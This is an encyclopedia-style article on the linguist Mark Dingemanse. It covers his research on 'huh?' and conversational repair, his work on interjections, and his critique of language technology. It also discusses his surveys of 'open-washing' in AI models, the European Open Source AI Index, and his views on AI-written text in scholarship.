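Listeners in every language studied had the same three options. They could signal a problem without specifying it ("huh?"), ask about one part of what they had heard ("who?"), or offer their own version for confirmation ("she had a boy?"). These made up 92% of cases on average, and most of the rest combined them.

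People tended to make the most specific request they could. The estimated probability of an open request, such as "huh?", was 39% in ordinary conditions, but 78% when there had been noise and 76% when the listener had been busy with something else. If a first open request did not solve the problem, the probability that the next request would also be open was 17%. Languages differed in how often speakers used open requests, but the same circumstances made these requests more or less likely in all the languages studied.

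Repairs were also short. On average, they were about as long as the single turn that caused the trouble, even though each repair takes two turns. When the team compared repairs with randomly chosen turns instead, the repairs were 1.7 times as long as those turns. Listeners did a larger share of the work when their requests were more specific, with "huh?" the least specific and a full guess the most.

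The study shows that people's choices save effort for the pair, but it cannot show their motives. Dingemanse and colleagues saw an element of altruism in these choices, because a listener who cared only about their own effort would always say "huh?". But a selfish listener might also ask "who?", since that is likely to get the missing name sooner and avoid a second failed attempt.

### The Ig Nobel Prize

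The repair study came out on 16 September 2015. The next day Dingemanse, Torreira and Enfield received the Ig Nobel Prize for Literature for the "Huh?" paper. The magazine *Annals of Improbable Research* awards the Ig Nobels for research that makes people laugh and then think, and Nobel laureates hand them out at Harvard. The organisers had written about the paper the day after it appeared, in Improbable Research's *Huh here, Huh there, Huh everywhere?* (2013), which recommended saying "huh" aloud on hearing about it.

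According to the Max Planck Society's *Is "huh" a universal word?*, none of the winners could travel to the Ig Nobel ceremony, so they sent a video. Speeches are limited to 60 seconds, and Dingemanse said the organisers had confirmed theirs as the shortest ever. He left people to guess what was in it. In the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Ig Nobel prize for MPI researchers* (2015), he described the winning study as "bycatch" from the larger project on misunderstandings and hoped the prize would draw attention to the rest. In the University of Sydney's *Huh?* (2015), Enfield, by then a professor in Australia, said the award was fitting because misunderstandings also make people laugh and then think.

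### The small words of conversation

The 2013 paper noted that "mm", "uh" and "oh" also have close counterparts in unrelated languages. Dingemanse pursued this in his Vidi project, Elementary Particles of Conversation, which compared recordings from dozens of languages. The project also led to his work on open AI models.

Dingemanse told Scientific American that about one in seven utterances is an interjection, and that one occurs every 12 seconds. At that rate, interjections are roughly seven times as frequent as repairs of all kinds, so "huh?" can account for only a small part of them. Many of the others are words like "mhm", which the project's page, Elementary Particles of Conversation, calls "words below the waterline" because they keep a conversation steady without attracting much notice.

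Linguists have often treated interjections as marginal. Felix Ameka, Dingemanse's role model at Leiden, called them "the universal yet neglected part of speech" in 1992. In *Interjections* (2023), Dingemanse wrote that too many grammars still neglected them. He argued that interjections are among the most frequent words in conversation and among the first children produce, and that no other kind of word has a better claim to exist in every language.

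According to Radboud University, the project found words like "mhm" all over the world, in a form well suited to showing that the listener is paying attention and expects the speaker to go on. A listener can say "mhm" with closed lips and hardly interrupt, whereas "huh?" is meant to stop the speaker. Similar forms in many languages suggest a common pressure, but they don't show that the forms are "perfectly adapted", as the university describes them. To show that, researchers would have to compare them with the alternatives.

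The project also included computer models of repair, developed with the Radboud researchers Mark Blokpoel and Iris van Rooij. Working out a complicated meaning can be too much for a listener alone. In the models, a listener who could ask for clarification shared this work with the speaker, which the team regarded as a form of distributed cognition, or thinking spread over more than one person. The models show that repair can make communication more efficient. They do not show how much people rely on it for this, although the division of work in the 2015 recordings is consistent with their doing so.

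### Interaction and the mind

In *Beyond Single-Mindedness* (2023), an eight-page manifesto for the cognitive sciences, Dingemanse and 27 co-authors, including Liesenfeld, Ameka and Enfield, extended the argument from language to thinking in general. Experimenters usually study people one at a time, to keep the influence of others out of the results. *Beyond Single-Mindedness* proposes that interaction helps make up cognition and that researchers should put it at the centre. It calls this change a figure-ground reversal, as when someone looking at a drawing of a vase suddenly sees two faces.

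The practical advice is easy to accept, since nobody could have discovered the principles of repair by testing people one at a time. The claim about what cognition is made of is harder to support with recordings of conversations. Two people may clear up a misunderstanding together while each still does their own thinking, and a recording would look the same whether their thinking was shared or separate.

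In a personal essay, *Does the enlightenment of cognitive science rely on letting go*, Bayram (2023) called the manifesto groundbreaking and asked whether the field should give up the concept of an individual mind. That question goes further than the manifesto, which proposed only that the interactive stance become "a key part of the conceptual toolkit" of cognitive scientists.

In *Interactive repair and the foundations of language* (2024), Dingemanse and Enfield returned to repair, connecting it with two basic properties of language. One is reflexivity, the ability to use language to talk about language, as in "what did you say?". The other is accountability. People also use repair to hold each other to social norms in public. For example, a sharp "sorry?" after a rude remark may be a demand to take it back. Dingemanse and Enfield also recommended repair as a way to study how people keep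 track of what they and others have understood.

Most of this evidence comes from people talking in person. *Conversational repairs on Reddit*, a 2025 study of the discussion site, found that users often started repairs but often left them unfinished. A request for clarification is much easier to ignore when it comes from a stranger online than from someone in the same room.

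## Language technology and the blog The Ideophone

Dingemanse's work on AI grew out of his Vidi project on interjections, the small words such as "mhm" that people use all the time in conversation. Developers of speech software often try to filter these words out. On his blog, Dingemanse described "a minor industry" in speech science and language processing that detects and removes "disfluencies", and he took a post by two Google employees as typical of the mainstream view. Removing interjections can make a transcript more readable, but it can do harm in a voice assistant, where a "huh?" may be the only sign that the user has not understood. Dingemanse wrote that his group's research showed that treating talk as "sanitised text" can make voice interfaces worse, though he admitted that this was still a minority position.

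### From text to talk

In *From text to talk* (2022), Dingemanse and Liesenfeld criticized language technology for relying mainly on written text, most of it from a few large languages. People everywhere learn to speak in conversation, and writing leaves out much of what they do there. A newspaper archive, for example, contains no pauses, no overlapping speech and hardly any "mhm". Linguists who document the world's languages have recorded a great deal of informal talk, which engineers have barely used. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld used conversations in 63 languages from 26 families to show what these recordings reveal about how people time their turns, how one turn leads to the next and what people get done by talking.

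In a companion paper, *Building and curating conversational corpora for diversity-aware language science and technology* (2022), Liesenfeld and Dingemanse explained how to prepare such recordings, surveying 67 languages and varieties from 28 phyla, or large groupings of related languages. They specified a common format and ways to check the timing of turns. Without reliable times, a transcript cannot show whether a reply came late or overlapped with someone else's words. They also used the conversations in a case study of speech recognition.

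Recorded talk is in short supply, so it is more promising as a test of language technology than as a replacement for text. Dingemanse's 2015 study of repair, for example, had only about four hours of conversation per language. That is far too little to train a modern speech recogniser from scratch, but enough to find out whether an existing one drops interjections or fails when two people speak at once.

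Engineers have covered more languages since then, but not always with real conversation. *IndicTalk* (2026) presents a large collection of conversations in Indian languages, generated automatically from news articles and blogs. The paper acknowledges that the collection may miss disfluencies and dialect differences, and that it leans towards formal subjects. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld described much the same problem in 2022.

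### Futures of Language

Dingemanse's Vici project, Futures of Language, extends this argument. He wrote in Radboud University's notice of his chair that most language technology puts "text over talk, information over interaction, and algorithms over agency", and he wants to know what happens if researchers reverse these priorities.

The project has three strands, which Radboud University described when he won the grant:

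- **Language as technology.** The team compares social interaction in different languages. Dingemanse regards language as probably humanity's most flexible technology, and he sees its present diversity as a guide to what it could become.
- **Language technology.** The team studies the ideas about language that developers build into chatbots and voice assistants, often without consulting linguists. One such idea is that language mainly conveys information.
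- **Language about technology.** The team studies how people talk about machines. Dingemanse's example is "ChatGPT misunderstood but at least it apologized", which makes it easier to believe that the program understands things and can take responsibility for them.

Many people are sure that animals have no language but think that computers may well master it. In an essay on *The Ideophone*, Dingemanse asked what conception of language makes both beliefs possible.

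In the February 2024 announcement of the grant, Dingemanse said that tools like Alexa "still feel quite clunky" and were far from how people talk to each other. This was fair at the time, but voice systems soon changed. In May 2024 OpenAI presented GPT-4o, which by the company's figures replied to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, only slightly slower than people in conversation. Other developers have built "full-duplex" systems, which can listen and speak at the same time, as people do. *A Harness for Synthesizing Diverse Naturalistic Full-Duplex Conversations* (2026), which is about producing artificial conversations of this kind, cites research on turn-taking by Torreira, who worked with Dingemanse on "huh?".

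His remark is therefore out of date on speed. He also said that technology often catered to only a few languages, which is less true now that Meta's speech recogniser Omnilingual ASR covers more than 1,600. But a fast reply in the right language can still be a poor contribution to a conversation. When people miss a name, they tend to ask "who?". Dingemanse's own research suggests testing whether a voice system does the same, instead of guessing the name or asking the user to repeat everything, which is a harder test.

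### Surveys of "open" AI

Researchers need access to more than a system's answers to understand why it behaves as it does. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it was withdrawing Codex, a model for writing computer code. In *Opening up ChatGPT*, Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023) estimated that the withdrawal undermined the reproducibility of at least 100 research papers. Their study, funded by the Vidi grant, surveyed more open alternatives to ChatGPT.

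Developers make such a chatbot by training a base model on a huge amount of text and then tuning it to follow instructions, often with people's ratings of its answers. Liesenfeld and colleagues found 15 projects that aimed to do this openly and judged each on 13 features. All 15 were considerably more open than ChatGPT, but many had inherited undocumented data from the base model they used. At most half shared their tuning data, and none had published a peer-reviewed paper about its system.

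Researchers made a dataset called Baize by having ChatGPT chat with itself, and released it for research use only. According to Liesenfeld and colleagues, the Falcon models incorporated Baize, although Falcon's developer advertised the models for commercial use.

A year later, *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse 2024) extended the survey to 40 text generators and six image generators. Roughly the bottom third of the text generators shared little except their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. People can run and adapt a model with its weights, but they cannot see what went into it. Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral all ranked low.

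Liesenfeld and Dingemanse used the term "open-washing" for the practice of calling such models open. A company announces an "open source" model in a blog post with a table of impressive test results, and newspapers repeat the label. The company gets credit for openness without exposing its training data to scientists or lawyers. Stable Diffusion was the exception among the image generators. Its training data were open to inspection, so auditors could find the pornography and harmful stereotypes in them. This gave its makers worse publicity than secrecy would have, which helps explain why other companies avoid openness.

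### How a model gets its grade

For the 2024 survey, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse judged each model on 14 equally weighted features. An open feature earns 1 point, a partly open one 0.5 and a closed one 0. They illustrated the method with BloomZ, from the BigScience research collaboration, and Meta's Llama 2, both promoted as open source. Their findings on ten of the features follow.

| Feature | BloomZ | Llama 2 |
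|---|---|---|
| Source code | Code for training, tuning and running the model | Only scripts for running it |
| Training text | Documented in detail | "A new mix of data from publicly available sources" |
| Base model weights | Available | Available after filling in a consent form |
| Tuning data | Documented public collection of prompts | Over a million human comparisons, undisclosed |
| Tuned model weights | Available | Available on request |
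| Peer-reviewed papers | Several | None |
| Data sheet | Yes | No |
| Installable package | No | No |
| Access over the internet (API) | Yes | Only after signing up |
| Licence | Open-source for the code; limits on harmful use for the weights | Meta's own, also with limits on use |

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse concluded that only BloomZ had a substantial claim to be open source and that Llama 2 was "at best open weights". BloomZ did not get full marks because it does not come as an installable package.

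Because the total score weights every feature equally, a developer who concealed the training text, the tuning data and the data sheet but opened everything else would still get 11 points out of 14. This does not reflect Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's own priorities very well, since they consider missing data the worst problem in the field. They suggested giving the data more weight where users need to know about it. Preferences also differ between fields. Kalra and Dingemanse (2025) reported that music researchers surveyed for MusGO, a version of the framework for music generators, considered some features, including code and model weights, more essential than others.

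The grades for data are also less exact than they look. Even the developers of the most open models in the survey described their training data instead of sharing it directly, and they often left out how they had processed the text. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse admitted that they were "only scraping the surface here". A high grade does not mean that a model is capable, safe or lawful.

### The European Open Source AI Index

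Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) launched the European Open Source AI Index on 24 February 2025, because few people want to read a very large table. Visitors can search and filter the models, compare them side by side and see the evidence for each judgment. The index now uses 15 features, grouped under availability, documentation and access. Its founders compare it to the World Press Freedom Index, which also combines several measures into a ranking. According to the index, a small team of academics and volunteers runs it as a non-profit resource at Radboud.

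The 27 August 2026 version of the index lists more than 120 models. YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in China, comes first, followed by Apertus from the Swiss AI Initiative. BloomZ is still near the top. All of Meta's own Llama models are in the bottom third, but its Omnilingual ASR does much better. Lumo, an assistant from the privacy company Proton, is last, and the index's reviewers called it the least open "open" assistant.

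The reviewers also called BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, the "original sin" of open-washing. Yet BERT ranks well above the latest Llama and Mistral models in the index, and by that standard Google was more open in 2018 than many companies that claim to be open today.

Keeping the index current is hard for a small team. The August 2026 list still had DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, two Chinese models whose successors had been available since at least April. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, now offers an alternative called the Openness Index. According to its *Openness Index Methodology*, this index also combines several measures, covering both the availability of the weights and how much developers disclose about data and methods.

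### Other definitions of open-source AI

People who define open-source AI disagree mainly about whether openness comes in degrees and whether it has to include the training data. The Open Source Initiative, which approves licences for open-source software, adopted a yes-or-no definition in October 2024. The definition requires the code, the weights and detailed information about the training data, but not always the data themselves. In a forum thread started by juliaferraioli, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse questioned whether a yes-or-no definition was wise. They expected companies to lobby to weaken any single criterion, as multinationals had done with fair-trade coffee standards.

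The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses a broader notion of AI openness. Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth* describes it as public availability and ease of access across many components, including datasets, safety tools and computing power.

A more practical objection came up at a workshop in June 2026. *Open source in the AI age* records the view that open weights without any information about training data are "fine for a large share of applications". This seems right for a company that only wants to run a model on its own computers, but it is wrong for a scientist who wants to know whether a model can solve a problem or has already seen the answer. Radboud University's account of the 2024 study makes this point about exams, which may in effect be open-book for ChatGPT.

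Lawmakers need a yes-or-no test of openness because the EU's AI Act treats open models more leniently. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accept that regulators could set a cut-off on a graded scale. They were writing about a draft of the Act, and feared that companies would escape scrutiny by attaching an open licence to the weights. The final Act partly confirms this fear, since it exempts providers from some documentation duties if they use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. But these providers must still publish a summary of the training content, and the exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risks.

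Companies have reasons for secrecy other than avoiding scrutiny. Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (2026) found that copyright rules hold back even publicly funded groups that want to build open models. A developer who publishes a full list of sources also makes it easier for rights holders to sue.

Safety is the other common reason given for keeping models closed, and Liesenfeld and Dingemanse treated it mostly as a pretext. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) also rejects the idea that "secret is safer", on the grounds that closed systems hide mistakes. Both dismiss the risk of releasing weights too quickly, since nobody can recall them and users can remove the safeguards. But that risk is a poor excuse for open-washing, because companies that release the weights and hide the data have already taken it, while withholding what outsiders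 would need to check the model.

### The blog

Dingemanse has written *The Ideophone* since 2007, when he was a new PhD candidate. By his own account on the blog, his supervisor called him in after a few months, worried that he was wasting his time and giving away his best ideas, and asked why he was not writing papers. Dingemanse was having too much fun to stop. A year later he submitted one of his posts to *Science* as a commentary, and the journal published it. His supervisor called him in again and conceded that blogging was "not so useless after all".

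In the first year of *The Ideophone*, Dingemanse (2007) wrote about the internet word "w00t" and began a series on early sources for African ideophones, starting with an 1857 work on Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo. In 2020 he marked the death of William Samarin, the specialist who had tried to get people to explain ideophones without gesturing. Other posts deal with knots, interjections, and how academics choose which papers to put on their home pages.

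One short post explains the origin of the name of Zotero, a free reference manager. Dingemanse believes the post is the only scientific documentation of that origin, and it has received over 15 scholarly citations. Rogue Scholar, an archive for science blogs, makes some such posts safer to cite by preserving them and giving them DOIs, the permanent identifiers that journals use for articles.

He also writes about academic publishing, often angrily. He accused Oxford University Press of tracking its readers and of treating authors as pirates for sharing their own articles. After someone plagiarised him, he decided that the larger problem was predatory journals, which charge authors for publication and skip peer review. In his view, they deprive inexperienced researchers of the chance to learn from criticism. He is involved in an alternative as an adviser and series editor at Language Science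 Press, which publishes linguistics books that are free to read.

### Synthetic text in scholarship

When Language Science Press asked its advisers about AI in submissions, Dingemanse recommended a clear policy that discourages authors from submitting synthetic text. He objects partly to the quantity of such text, and warned in *The Ideophone* that language models make it trivial to produce endless plausible text, and that new models would then be trained on this "uninformation". He later found a Rogue Scholar blog publishing posts such as "Animals that start with P", and explained why synthetic text has no place in scholarly blogging.

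His other objections would apply even to a single article. Scholars work out what they think by writing, so an author who hands over the writing may also give up some of the thinking. Dingemanse also raises reproducibility, which is hard to achieve with tools that a company can change or withdraw, as OpenAI did with Codex. He advises researchers tempted by a new tool to start from their own values and ask how they can do the best science, instead of seeking permission for a particular use.

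He is especially critical when researchers use English to stand in for every other language. One preprint, which used AI to estimate the age at which people learn words, suggested that such English-based estimates would be particularly valuable for languages with few resources. Dingemanse responded sarcastically. His criticism is sound, because the estimates are hardest to check in the languages with the least data.

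Many publishers now allow authors to use AI if they disclose it and take responsibility for the result. According to Science Editor, policies have generally moved in this direction since ChatGPT appeared. The *Science* journals and the University of Hong Kong, for example, first imposed strict restrictions and later relaxed them. The best argument for permitting disclosed use is fairness, because researchers whose first language is not English find it harder to publish, and a language model offers them cheap help that native speakers do not need. In De Gruyter's *Navigating Generative AI in Academic Publishing*, Benjamin Luke Moorhouse reports that most of the editors in a study did not mind authors using AI to improve their English, and some welcomed it, but they worried that authors who relied on it too much would lose their own voice.

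This argument should carry some weight with Dingemanse, who is not a native English speaker. His objection about thinking is convincing when a model supplies a paper's argument, but much less so when an author has worked out the argument and only wants help with the grammar. In practice the two uses are hard to separate, because a program that rewrites a clumsy sentence can also change a claim. Disclosure does not prevent that, but it helps editors and reviewers know where to look. A ban would give authors who had used AI for their English a reason to hide it.
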